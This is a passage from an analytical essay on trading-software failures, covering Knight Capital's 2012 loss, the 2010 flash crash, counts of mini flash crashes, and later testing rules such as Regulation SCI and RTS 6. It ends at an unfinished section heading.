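Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician forgot to copy it to the last of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight didn't require anyone to check it.

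The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1. Some orders for the program were eligible to trade before the market opened, and as SMARS processed them, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

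When the market opened, seven servers handled the program's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the customers had their shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is an average of roughly 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by over 10%.

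Knight had live controls, but most acted on orders before they reached SMARS. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault almost at once. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but no system stopped orders when the account exceeded it. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing at the open, but their screen showed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

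Knight's technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a sensible response to most bad software releases, but here the previous version contained the fault. Incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg, so it began running on those seven servers too.

NYSE officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot. But nobody at the firm managed to stop the program for more than half an hour (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*). Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

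### Why the loss grew from $440 million to over $460 million

The day after the failure, Knight announced that it had sold off the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million" (quoted in The Global Treasurer, *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch*, 2012). Most news reports that week used this figure.

In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital raised the total to $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. The fees account for only a small part of the increase. Knight doesn't seem to have explained why its trading loss was $17.6 million higher than it first announced, though WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* calls the earlier number an estimate. The SEC's figure of over $460 million is close to Knight's total, but the SEC attributes all of it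 to the unwanted positions.

By either figure, Knight lost about four times its 2011 profit in one morning. It survived by raising $400 million on August 6 from investors, who received preferred stock convertible into about 73% of the company.

### The case for a deadline

The NYSE's Retail Liquidity Program let trading firms compete to offer ordinary investors slightly better prices than the public quotes. By 2012, about a third of trading in NYSE-listed shares took place away from the exchange, and the program was meant to bring some of it back. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves NYSE's program to lure orders from individuals* (2012) described the approval as a setback for the Wall Street firms that were keeping individual investors' orders for themselves. Knight was therefore under pressure to be ready on August 1, and a few microseconds of latency made no difference to that.

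The dates do look tight at first:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 19, 2011 | The NYSE proposes the program |
| November 9, 2011 | The SEC publishes the proposal for comment |
| February 7, 2012 | The SEC opens proceedings on whether to reject it |
| May 4, 2012 | The SEC gives itself more time to decide |
| July 3, 2012 | The SEC approves the program |
| July 27, 2012 | Knight begins installing its new code |
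| August 1, 2012 | The program opens and Knight's router fails |

The program launched only 29 days after approval, but Knight had known about the proposal for much longer. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), the SEC's approval notice, shows that the NYSE filed it more than nine months before the program opened. August 1 may not have been the last possible launch date. The version the SEC was considering in February gave the NYSE up to 90 days after approval to start, which would have allowed a launch as late as October 1. NYSE Euronext, the exchange's owner, announced the August 1 date when it received approval.

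The public record doesn't establish when Knight began work on the new code, and the SEC gives no start date. NYSE officials told Fortune (*In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes*, 2012) that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the exchange's new system earlier that year. That suggests Knight started some of its preparations well before July, though the officials had an interest in showing that the exchange had given firms enough notice. But the New York Times reported in *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012) that Knight had changed its code "over the last several weeks".

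Both accounts could be right. A firm can test its connection to an exchange early and leave the changes to its own router until it knows the program will go ahead. In May the SEC still hadn't decided, so Knight had a reason not to spend much on software it might never use. In that case, the slow approval may have shortened the schedule as much as the wish to beat rivals did.

The Times article also has the best evidence of a competitive motive. People briefed on the matter said Knight pushed to have its system ready so that it could keep its customers, and that taking part on the first day would bring extra profits and bragging rights. At least two competitors said they had chosen not to write new software for the opening. The head of equity trading at another firm called the time between approval and launch "incredibly quick". All these sources were anonymous, and the competitors stood to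 gain if Knight's customers thought it reckless. Still, their decision to wait shows that a firm in this business could choose to sit out the first day.

Knight's executives don't seem to have said publicly that they had to join on August 1. Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, called the problem "a bug, but a large bug" in an interview the next day and said it had "nothing to do" with the NYSE, according to Bloomberg's *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug* (2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) reported that in September he presented it as an example of operational risk and said Knight would soon appoint a new risk officer. We can infer little from his silence about a rush, because an executive facing lawsuits had good reasons not to admit to one.

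Later retellings make much more confident claims. Dolfing (2019), a consultant's case study that lists only the SEC's order as a source, says Knight's programmers "worked feverishly" and blames the firm for allowing only thirty days to write, test and install the changes. It also says that Joyce had doubted the SEC would approve the program and then insisted on taking part. None of these claims appear in the order, though they would fit a late start well. The case study also dates the approval to early June, about a month too early. The thirty days seem to be the gap between approval and launch, which Dolfing treats as the time Knight spent on the software.

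### What the first day was worth

Even if Knight did hurry, it may have done so for very little money. Investors traded almost 2.7 million shares through the program on August 9, according to Financial Advisor's *BATS Plans Retail Stock Program To Rival NYSE Initiative*. That was less than a tenth of one percent of the 3.1 billion shares Knight's market-making unit had traded on an average day in June.

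By a rough calculation, staying out of the program for a month would have cost Knight less than $200,000, even if it would otherwise have handled every order. Excluding the August loss, Knight's market makers earned about one basis point (a hundredth of a percent) on the value they traded that quarter. At an assumed average price of $30 a share, that comes to about $8,000 a day on the program's 2.7 million shares.

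Nobody at Knight could have known that volume in advance, and it might have been higher if Knight's failure hadn't frightened people. Knight may also have been more worried about losing existing business. A retail broker that wanted access to the program on the first day could have switched its orders to a competitor for good. The toy model of when to launch doesn't include this loss, which could easily have been larger than the program's own profits.

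Competition between exchanges added to the work of every firm that traded on them. Fortune counted 35 changes to the NYSE's trading rules and 93 to Nasdaq's in 2012 by August 8. Christopher Nagy, who advised trading firms, told the magazine that the industry needed to slow down "to give people time to test". Competition could plausibly reduce testing in this way even at firms that aren't trying to be first. However, the NYSE had made 143 changes in 2008 and 73 in 2011, so its pace was falling when Knight failed.

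### Mistakes that a deadline cannot explain

The first two mistakes happened years before the NYSE proposed its program. Haste may have caused some of the others, although the SEC doesn't attribute any of them to it.

| Mistake | When | Could the August 1 launch explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Power Peg on live servers | From 2003 | No |
| Moving the counter without retesting Power Peg | 2005 | No |
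| Reusing Power Peg's flag | While preparing for the program | Possibly |
| Missing one of eight servers | Late July 2012 | Possibly |
| Requiring no second check | Before the program opened, start unknown | Unlikely |
| Having no adequate checks on the router's output | By July 2011 at the latest | No |
| Not reading the warning emails | August 1, 2012 | Unlikely |
| Removing the new code from seven servers | August 1, 2012 | No, staff were reacting to the failure |

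The server without the new code also shows the limits of testing the code itself. The code worked on all seven servers that had it, so another month of simulation would probably have gone well too. Knight had installed it in stages, which is usually a precaution, but no orders for the program could arrive until the program opened, so the first few days did not expose the problem on the eighth server.

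The most useful precautions would have taken little effort. According to the SEC, a written procedure for a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the failure. Comparing the files on eight servers should take minutes, which Knight could have found in even the tightest schedule. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have revealed the broken counter, and nobody has suggested that the NYSE or anyone else was rushing Knight then.

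Other groups at Knight had written procedures for developing and installing code, but the SMARS group did not. Knight therefore knew how to do good change management (approving, recording and installing changes to live software) and could afford it. The SEC doesn't give a reason for the difference. The SMARS group may have been under more pressure to release quickly, or its managers may have been less careful.

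The experience of the other firms that joined the program also suggests that the deadline alone wasn't enough to cause the failure. They had the same launch date, and Fortune reported that Knight's rivals didn't appear to have had similar problems. But it isn't clear how many of them wrote new software for August 1, which weakens the comparison.

The SEC mentions the launch date only as background and names no deadline or rival as a cause. Its case concerned the market access rule, which a firm can violate without rushing. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that this was the SEC's first case under the rule and that several findings concerned the installation and retesting of code. The SEC's announcement summarized the failure as two technology missteps, moving code in 2005 and the faulty installation in July 2012.

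Knight's shareholders also sued, and the suit settled for $13 million, slightly more than the $12 million Knight paid the SEC. Saxena White's *Knight Capital Group, Inc* summarizes the complaint, which alleged that the firm lacked basic controls while telling investors that it managed its risks carefully. The summary doesn't mention a rushed launch. The lawyers may have left out a deadline because the shareholders had to show that Knight had misled them, and long-standing weaknesses supported that claim better than one hurried month would have.

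### The warning of October 2011

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, in a failure that involved no product launch. It had used test data one weekend to practice recovering from a disaster, and when trading began on Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate quotes.

Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line to its disaster recovery checklist about checking the test data. These changes would all help if the same thing happened again, but Knight didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, or what would stop them. The SEC found that Knight reacted to such events "narrowly", fixing the exact problem but not the underlying weakness.

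A broader review might well have covered SMARS, which had no adequate check on the orders it sent out. Knight had the same nine months to carry out such a review and to prepare for the NYSE's program. Its periodic reviews in this period didn't consider whether the router could malfunction or whether old code on the servers needed controls. In March 2012 Joyce signed the annual certificate that the rule required, believing that Knight complied. The compliance staff were still adding important systems to the list of those they were supposed to review.

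Knight had software problems at least a decade before the August 2012 failure. According to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, the company's stock was trading at 14 cents on Joyce's first day in June 2002. A trader had tried to sell about a million shares of a penny stock, and the software had sold Knight's own shares instead.

### Which explanation fits

Weak process best explains the failure. It accounts for the abandoned code, the missing retest, the lack of a second check, the unread emails and the narrow response to the October loss. It also explains how one technician's small mistake could nearly bankrupt the firm. The only thing it doesn't explain is the date, August 1, which was when the NYSE's program opened. If the NYSE had opened the program two months later and Knight had installed the same code in the same way, the eighth server would have failed then.

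A deadline alone doesn't explain the failure well, because it can't explain why nothing caught the mistake. It could explain why someone reused an old flag and why the technician missed a server, but people also do these things when they have plenty of time.

The deadline and the missing second check could have combined to cause the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that technicians miss a server in 2% of installations when they aren't rushed and 5% when they are, and that a second person catches nine out of ten such mistakes. A rushed firm without a second check then has a 5% chance of this failure. Removing the rush lowers that to 2%, while adding the check lowers it to 0.5% even if everyone is still rushed. In this example the deadline matters, but the missing check matters much more.

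This combined explanation is plausible, and the anonymous accounts in the Times give it some support, but it needs evidence that the SMARS group was less careful in July 2012 than usual. The SEC's findings suggest otherwise, because the group had no written procedure it could have skipped and Knight's controls had been inadequate for at least a year. Competition may have shaped those habits over a longer period if managers kept choosing new features over maintenance, but the SEC's account doesn't show that they did. The Knight case is therefore strong evidence that a large, experienced firm could compete at the top of this market with poor change management, but it provides little evidence that competition caused the poor change management.

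## The 2010 flash crash and counts of market disruptions

Unlike Knight's loss, which began on a single server, the flash crash of May 6, 2010 involved thousands of trading accounts. None of the main analyses attributes the crash to a bug in any firm's code.

### What happened on May 6, 2010

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published the official account that autumn, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings. Share prices had been volatile all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that made it sell.

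High-frequency firms and longer-term investors bought many of the contracts at first. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They also sold S&P 500 funds or the shares themselves, which pushed down stock prices too. The high-frequency firms soon resold what they had bought, often to each other. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

The selling algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterward.

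Some individual shares kept falling. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60% from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

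### Where the accounts differ

Kirilenko and colleagues used exchange records that identify the account behind every trade in the S&P 500 contract from May 3 to May 6. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. During the crash, these traders' buying and selling followed price changes as it had on the three previous days. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. But they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell sharply.

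This supports the official account but is not independent of it, because the agencies based part of their report on an early version of the paper. The market data company Nanex disagreed with both, arguing that the mutual fund's algorithm had only posted offers and waited for buyers. It blamed the crash on delays in price data and a very large volume of quotes. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study that found half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

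In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in London. He used spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them in order to mislead other traders. One of his programs placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) records that he ran it on May 6, 2010, from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. For about two hours, his orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book.

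Sarao admitted the findings in the order, including that his actions "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. He received a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The order's figures give some reason to doubt that Sarao contributed much to the crash. He switched this program on 3,653 times over several years, and the price fell by an average of slightly more than one tick, the smallest possible price change, while it was running. The contract lost nearly 5%, or roughly 200 ticks, in the three and a half minutes before the pause. He had also canceled the program's orders a minute or two before the steepest fall began, although he kept placing other fake orders by hand until 2:45.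 But the average may understate his effect that afternoon, since an order that moves a calm market by one tick can move a volatile one much further.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the best price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price changes. They concluded that he was very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some firms' algorithms had reacted to his orders, because outsiders don't know how those algorithms worked. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and the later research hasn't identified one.

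### Did any program fail a test it should have passed?

The mutual fund's algorithm apparently did what its user told it to do. Telling it to ignore the price was a poor choice, and a colleague who reviewed the settings might have asked for a price limit. But an ordinary back-test would probably not have exposed the danger, because the algorithm's own sales can't raise the volume in a replay of past data.

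The high-frequency traders' programs would probably have passed too. If they behaved on May 6 as they had on May 3, a test on ordinary market data would have shown nothing wrong with them. But the pattern Kirilenko and colleagues measured is an average across 16 accounts, so it could hide one malfunctioning program.

Sarao's programs had plenty of testing. He spent much of 2009 asking programmers for changes, and complained in one email that other traders kept filling his fake orders and that this was "costing me money". Each improvement made the software better at misleading the market. Testing checks whether a program does what its owner wants, so it doesn't protect against an owner who wants to do harm.

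The system that reports trades to the public is the best candidate for a failure that testing could have caught. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades in an S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. Traders who noticed stale prices may have withdrawn until they could trust the data again. If so, a load test with a much larger flow of trades could have revealed the weakness. But heavy trading could also have caused the delay without affecting anyone's decisions through it, and Aldrich and colleagues called their finding preliminary.

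### How well-tested programs can crash together

A simple model shows why testing the mutual fund's algorithm on its own would not have been enough. Suppose other traders buy and sell U contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells changes hands n times within the minute, counting the first sale. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, V. The next minute's volume is then

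U + 0.09·n·V

If 0.09n is less than 1, volume settles at U/(1 − 0.09n). With U at 10,000, an invented figure, the results are:

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grow without limit |

The loop makes volume grow without limit once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times. How often contracts change hands depends on how quickly other firms' programs resell them, which the mutual fund does not know or control. The high-frequency firms have the same problem, because their tests would have to include a large seller that responds to volume. The model leaves out prices, and in reality the algorithm would finish its order or run out of buyers long before volume became infinite.

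Safeguards can make the problem worse. A program that stops trading after a sharp price move protects its owner, so a firm would be right to install one. But if most market makers have the same safeguard, they may all stop trading at once, and the next sale then moves the price even further.

Finding such loops before they happen would require simulating the whole market, and researchers have built small versions of such a simulation. In one study, republished in HackerNoon's *How trading algorithms can trigger flash crashes*, researchers varied how many contracts market makers were willing to hold, what percentage of volume the selling algorithm aimed for, and how often longer-term investors traded. They simulated a crash many times under each set of conditions and took the median size. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast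 traders who take existing offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

These models can show that a combination is dangerous, but they can't certify a particular firm's new program. A simulation that could do so would need:

- the real programs of the largest firms, or at least their position limits and the conditions under which they stop trading;
- the links between markets, since the selling spread from futures to funds and shares;
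- the exchanges' own rules for pausing trading, and realistic delays in price data;
- human traders, some of whom switch their programs off when they are frightened.

Trading firms keep the first of these secret, so only a regulator or an exchange could plausibly collect them. It would have to collect them again often, because firms change their programs all the time.

No single firm has much reason to pay for this. A crash that many programs cause together spreads its losses over the whole market, and the firm whose new program triggered it may even make money. This is the gap between private and social incentives from the toy model of when to launch. A firm could test its own software for a year and still contribute to a flash crash. The May 6 crash is therefore almost no evidence that firms had cut their testing, and much better evidence that the usual tests, however long, leave out the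 other programs in the market.

### Counting very short price spikes

Counting crashes over many years might reveal a trend, which a single crash can't. Nanex noticed that individual shares often have miniature flash crashes lasting about a second. It defines one as a price change of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, during which the price moves in the same direction, up or down, at least ten times in a row.

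*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson et al., 2012) counted 18,520 of these events in US shares between 2006 and 2011. It concluded that the market had entered an "all-machine phase" in which sudden moves were frequent and ended before anyone could react. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) studied 5,140 spikes from four especially volatile months, which it put at 27.75% of all the spikes reported for 2006–2011. That implies a total of about 18,520, so both studies seem to have used the same list, in which case one count doesn't confirm the other.

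Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr published the most recent count in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025). They applied a nearly identical definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 stocks in both groups.

| Period | Stocks covered | Spikes | Spikes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | Whole US market | 18,520 | 257 |
| September 2008 | Whole US market | 1,058 | 1,058 |
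| October 2008 | Whole US market | 2,919 | 2,919 |
| November 2008 | Whole US market | 672 | 672 |
| May 2010 | Whole US market | 491 | 491 |
| 2014 | 100 stocks | 526 | 44 |
| 2021 | 100 stocks | 1,461 | 122 |

Almost a sixth of the spikes in the six-year total occurred in October 2008, the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. May 2010 had about a sixth as many, even though it included the flash crash and trading had become faster since 2008. If rushed software were the main cause of the spikes, it would be hard to explain why so many came in the worst month of a banking crisis.

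Golub and colleagues blame the price spikes they studied on the rules for how orders are sent to exchanges. Regulation NMS protects only the best price on each exchange. With an intermarket sweep order, a trader can match the best prices everywhere and then push the rest of a large order through one exchange's book, even if other exchanges have better prices further down their books. On October 7, 2008, a burst of 58 trades cut Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and all but the first were marked as sweep orders. The price recovered at once. Golub and colleagues traced 68% of their spikes to such orders.

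This directly contradicts Johnson and colleagues, who denied that a faulty rule was enough to explain the spikes. The sweep markings are good evidence of how the price moved, but not of why someone sent such a large order to one exchange. The sender could have been an impatient investor or a runaway program. At least one spike accompanied a software failure. During BATS's failed listing of its own shares, the price fell from $15.25 to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds.

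Henrichs and colleagues favor a third explanation, a brief shortage of waiting orders. The gap between the best bid and ask tended to widen before a spike, and most spikes came just after the market opened in the morning or closed in the afternoon, when many traders cancel their orders. If this explanation is right, it matters little whether a person or a program sends the order that sets off the spike. The researchers did not have the full order book, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

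### Did disruptions rise with the speed race and fall afterward?

The spike counts can't show whether spikes became more or less frequent after 2011, because no published series cited here covers the years before and after 2011 with the same stocks and the same method. The 2014 figure looks low beside the earlier ones mainly because it covers only 100 stocks. The studies also used data with different time resolutions.

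The only fair comparison, between 2014 and 2021, shows an increase in spikes of nearly 180%. But 444 of the 2021 spikes happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, January 28, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against the shares had to buy them back as the price soared. Without those spikes, the increase is about 93%. Spikes therefore became more common in these stocks long after high-frequency trading profits had peaked, which doesn't fit a simple explanation in which the race caused the spikes and they subsided when it ended.

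Volatility alone can change the count enormously, because the 0.8% threshold is fixed. If price changes followed a normal distribution and 0.8% was four standard deviations in a calm month, a change at least that large would occur about once in 16,000 intervals. Doubling volatility would make 0.8% only two standard deviations, and such changes would occur about once in 22 intervals. The count would rise some 700-fold with no change in software. Real price changes don't follow a normal distribution, and the true effect is surely smaller, but it could easily hide a change in the quality of testing. Trading volume also matters, since twice as many trades give twice as many chances for a spike.

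### Canceled trades, halts and outages

Canceled trades look closer to a count of mistakes, since exchanges cancel trades they consider clearly erroneous. But the count depends heavily on how far from the earlier price a trade must be before exchanges cancel it. On May 6 they set that threshold at 60% only after the market had closed, and an investor who sold at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. In September 2010 the SEC approved more precise limits, so figures from before and after that date measure different things.

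A single day can also dominate a count of canceled trades. The exchange that told the Chicago Fed it had one or two erroneous trades a day would need about 40 years, at two a day, to reach the 20,000 trades canceled after the crash of May 6. A chart of canceled trades would show a huge peak in 2010 and an apparent improvement afterward, regardless of any change in testing.

Changes in exchange rules can raise the number of trading halts and lower the number of canceled trades, even if firms test exactly as before. In June 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in large companies' shares for five minutes after a 10% move, and in 2013 they started replacing these pauses with price bands that prevent trades too far from recent prices. A faulty program that would once have caused hundreds of trades at absurd prices could now cause a halt instead. Halts also become more common when markets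 are volatile. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy drove share prices down sharply.

Exchange outages are the most direct sign of faulty systems, but they don't show up in the other counts. On August 22, 2013, Nasdaq stopped trading for about three hours after connection problems with another exchange overloaded the system that distributes prices. The Nasdaq index stayed at 3,631.17 throughout, so a count of price spikes would have shown no disruption. But a simple count of outages gives a three-hour failure the same weight as a ten-minute one.

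The record of outages also became more complete after 2011, because a later rule required exchanges to report system failures to the SEC. A rise in reports could therefore reflect more failures or better reporting. For trading firms, the market access rule may have lowered the count, because broker checks may have stopped faulty programs that would earlier have caused a visible disruption. If disruptions did fall after 2011, live controls could explain the fall just as well as longer tests could.

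A regulator could learn much more from the spike data than outside researchers can. The account records that Kirilenko and colleagues used show who made each trade, so the CFTC could identify the firm behind each sudden move in futures prices and ask when it had last changed its software. If these firms were several times more likely to have installed a new version in the week of a spike than in an average week, faulty releases would be a likely cause.

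## Testing after regulators began to require it

Supervisors can ask for a firm's test records even when nothing has gone wrong, so their reviews avoid the main weakness of enforcement cases, which cover only failures. They have had more to ask for since the failures of 2010–2012, because regulators then began to write testing into their rules. Five sets of standards matter most, but only two of them are binding:

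| Standard | Date | Who it is for | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry recommendations on software | March 2012 | Proprietary trading firms | Voluntary |
| Regulation SCI | Adopted November 2014 | US exchanges and other market infrastructure | In force |
| FINRA guidance on algorithmic strategies | March 2015 | US broker-dealers | Not binding |
| Regulation AT | Proposed in late 2015 | US futures exchanges and the firms that trade on them | Withdrawn in 2020 |
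| RTS 6 | Applied from January 2018 | Trading firms in the EU, with a UK version | In force |

FIA's two groups for proprietary trading firms published the industry recommendations four and a half months before Knight's failure. Representatives of a dozen member firms wrote them, according to FIA (2012). Don Wilson, who chaired the American group, hoped they would also show regulators what controls its members already had. Firms could ignore the recommendations without penalty, and those most likely to ignore them had probably not helped write them.

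Regulation SCI (short for "systems compliance and integrity") has legal force, but it covers the places where firms trade, not the firms. Its current text, in the US government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR, *Regulation SCI*, 2014), requires an exchange to have written procedures for testing its systems, and any changes to them, before they go live. The exchange must also run periodic stress tests. At least once a year, "objective personnel" must review its systems and how it develops software, and the exchange must send the results to its board and the SEC.

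If this rule had existed in 2010, Direct Edge's untested code would probably have broken it. The rule would not have applied to Infinium's algorithm, and probably not to Knight's router either. The SEC later proposed extending the rule to large broker-dealers, among others (*SEC Withdraws 14 Rulemaking Proposals*), but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said it did not intend to issue final rules (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025). US broker-dealers therefore still have only FINRA's guidance on this point, which suggests ways to develop, test and supervise trading programs but creates no new legal duty.

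RTS 6, the EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading and part of the MiFID II market rules, places testing duties directly on trading firms. A firm must test a program before deploying it and again after each substantial update, keep the test environment separate from live trading, and have someone chosen by senior management approve the launch. Its risk managers must assess every year whether the firm complies.

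Firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the EU markets regulator's advice to the national authorities that enforce the rules, explains this requirement. Doubling the recent peak allows for ordinary growth but not for every surge in orders. On the day of Facebook's IPO, Nasdaq received more than 12 times as many orders as it had used in its test.

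Neither Regulation SCI nor RTS 6 sets a minimum number of days for testing.

### When a change is big enough to test

A firm in a hurry can try to avoid retesting under RTS 6 by deciding that a change is too small to be material. ESMA defines a material change broadly, as any modification that may alter a program's behavior, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include a new way of setting prices, a move into another market, a different data feed, new kill-switch logic and retraining a machine-learning component. Firms told the Chicago Fed that they put some edits live within minutes. At least some of those edits would probably meet ESMA's definition, though a quick automated test might satisfy the rule.

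ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm raises a program's order size by 8% ten times, the orders end up more than twice as large, although no single step looked important.

Firms can also disagree about what counts as one strategy. One may treat its trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands. A supervisor who counts tests per strategy would therefore learn little about which firm tests more.

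In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat ESMA's briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect, even though it isn't binding.

### The US futures rule that never took effect

Regulation AT would have brought similar duties to US futures markets. In its proposal, the CFTC (2015) reported that automated systems had taken part in over 60% of futures trading volume over roughly the two years to October 2014. Some of the proprietary firms responsible for large volumes weren't registered with the agency. The proposal would have required firms to test all trading code and any changes to it before use, keep development separate from live trading, and run regular back-tests and stress tests.

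The CFTC presented the proposal as a way to combine earlier work by the industry and regulators into a single body of law, which suggests that some firms already ran such tests. Probably not all did, since there would then have been little point in making the tests compulsory, and the CFTC still listed malfunctioning and wrongly deployed algorithms among the risks of automated trading.

FIA had argued since at least 2013 that its members had adopted good controls voluntarily. If that was also true of testing, Regulation AT should have cost them little while raising costs for careless rivals. Lime Brokerage, in much the same position, had supported a ban on unfiltered access, but the industry fought Regulation AT. FIA's members may have tested less than it implied, or they may have tested well in ways that didn't match the draft's detailed requirements.

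The draft would also have let the CFTC inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. That code may be a firm's most valuable secret, so even firms that tested carefully had a reason to object. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, strongly criticized this provision. Opposition to the draft is therefore weak evidence that firms tested badly.

Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC never finished the rule. It withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted three broad principles that December. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. They must also apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange can require tests from the firms that trade on it, but the principles don't prescribe any.

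### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA has published two reviews of algorithmic trading controls. In the first, from February 2018, it found that firms were taking steps to reduce their risks but needed to improve in some areas, including their records of how they developed and tested programs.

The second, the August 2025 review of ten proprietary trading firms of different sizes, is the most detailed public account of testing under RTS 6. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and the evidence behind it, then requested more data and met the firms to discuss particular areas. This method is better for checking whether a firm has a procedure than whether developers follow it. The published findings don't include how long any program spent in testing.

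The firms launched programs slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades and examining the results closely. Before using a well-established program in another market, many also reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that trading firms now rush their launches, although the firms had a strong incentive to show the regulator their most careful work.

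Firms' simulations varied much more. Some used invented market crises, some replayed real ones, and some did both. The best firms quickly added each new crisis to their test data. But even replaying a real crisis can't reveal a feedback loop like the one in the flash crash.

Firms that bought algorithms from outside companies relied on the vendors to simulate them, and some didn't understand well how the vendors had developed the code. Some firms tested mainly whether a program worked. They paid more attention to its conduct, such as whether it might mislead other traders, when they reviewed trades afterward.

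Firms also differed in who could challenge a launch. At some firms, compliance staff questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market, and launches often needed approval from several departments. At others, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to question it effectively.

Most firms had a clear definition of a material change. Some went further and looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor, or required a senior manager to approve every change regardless of size. These are sensible defenses against a developer who wants to avoid a test. But some firms had basic weaknesses, such as testing programs without any written procedure, having out-of-date policies, or being unable to show clearly who was responsible for each stage of deployment.

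The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. It also used attestations (formal commitments by a firm's management) with two of them, according to its 2025 answer to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*.

### What ESMA and FINRA examined

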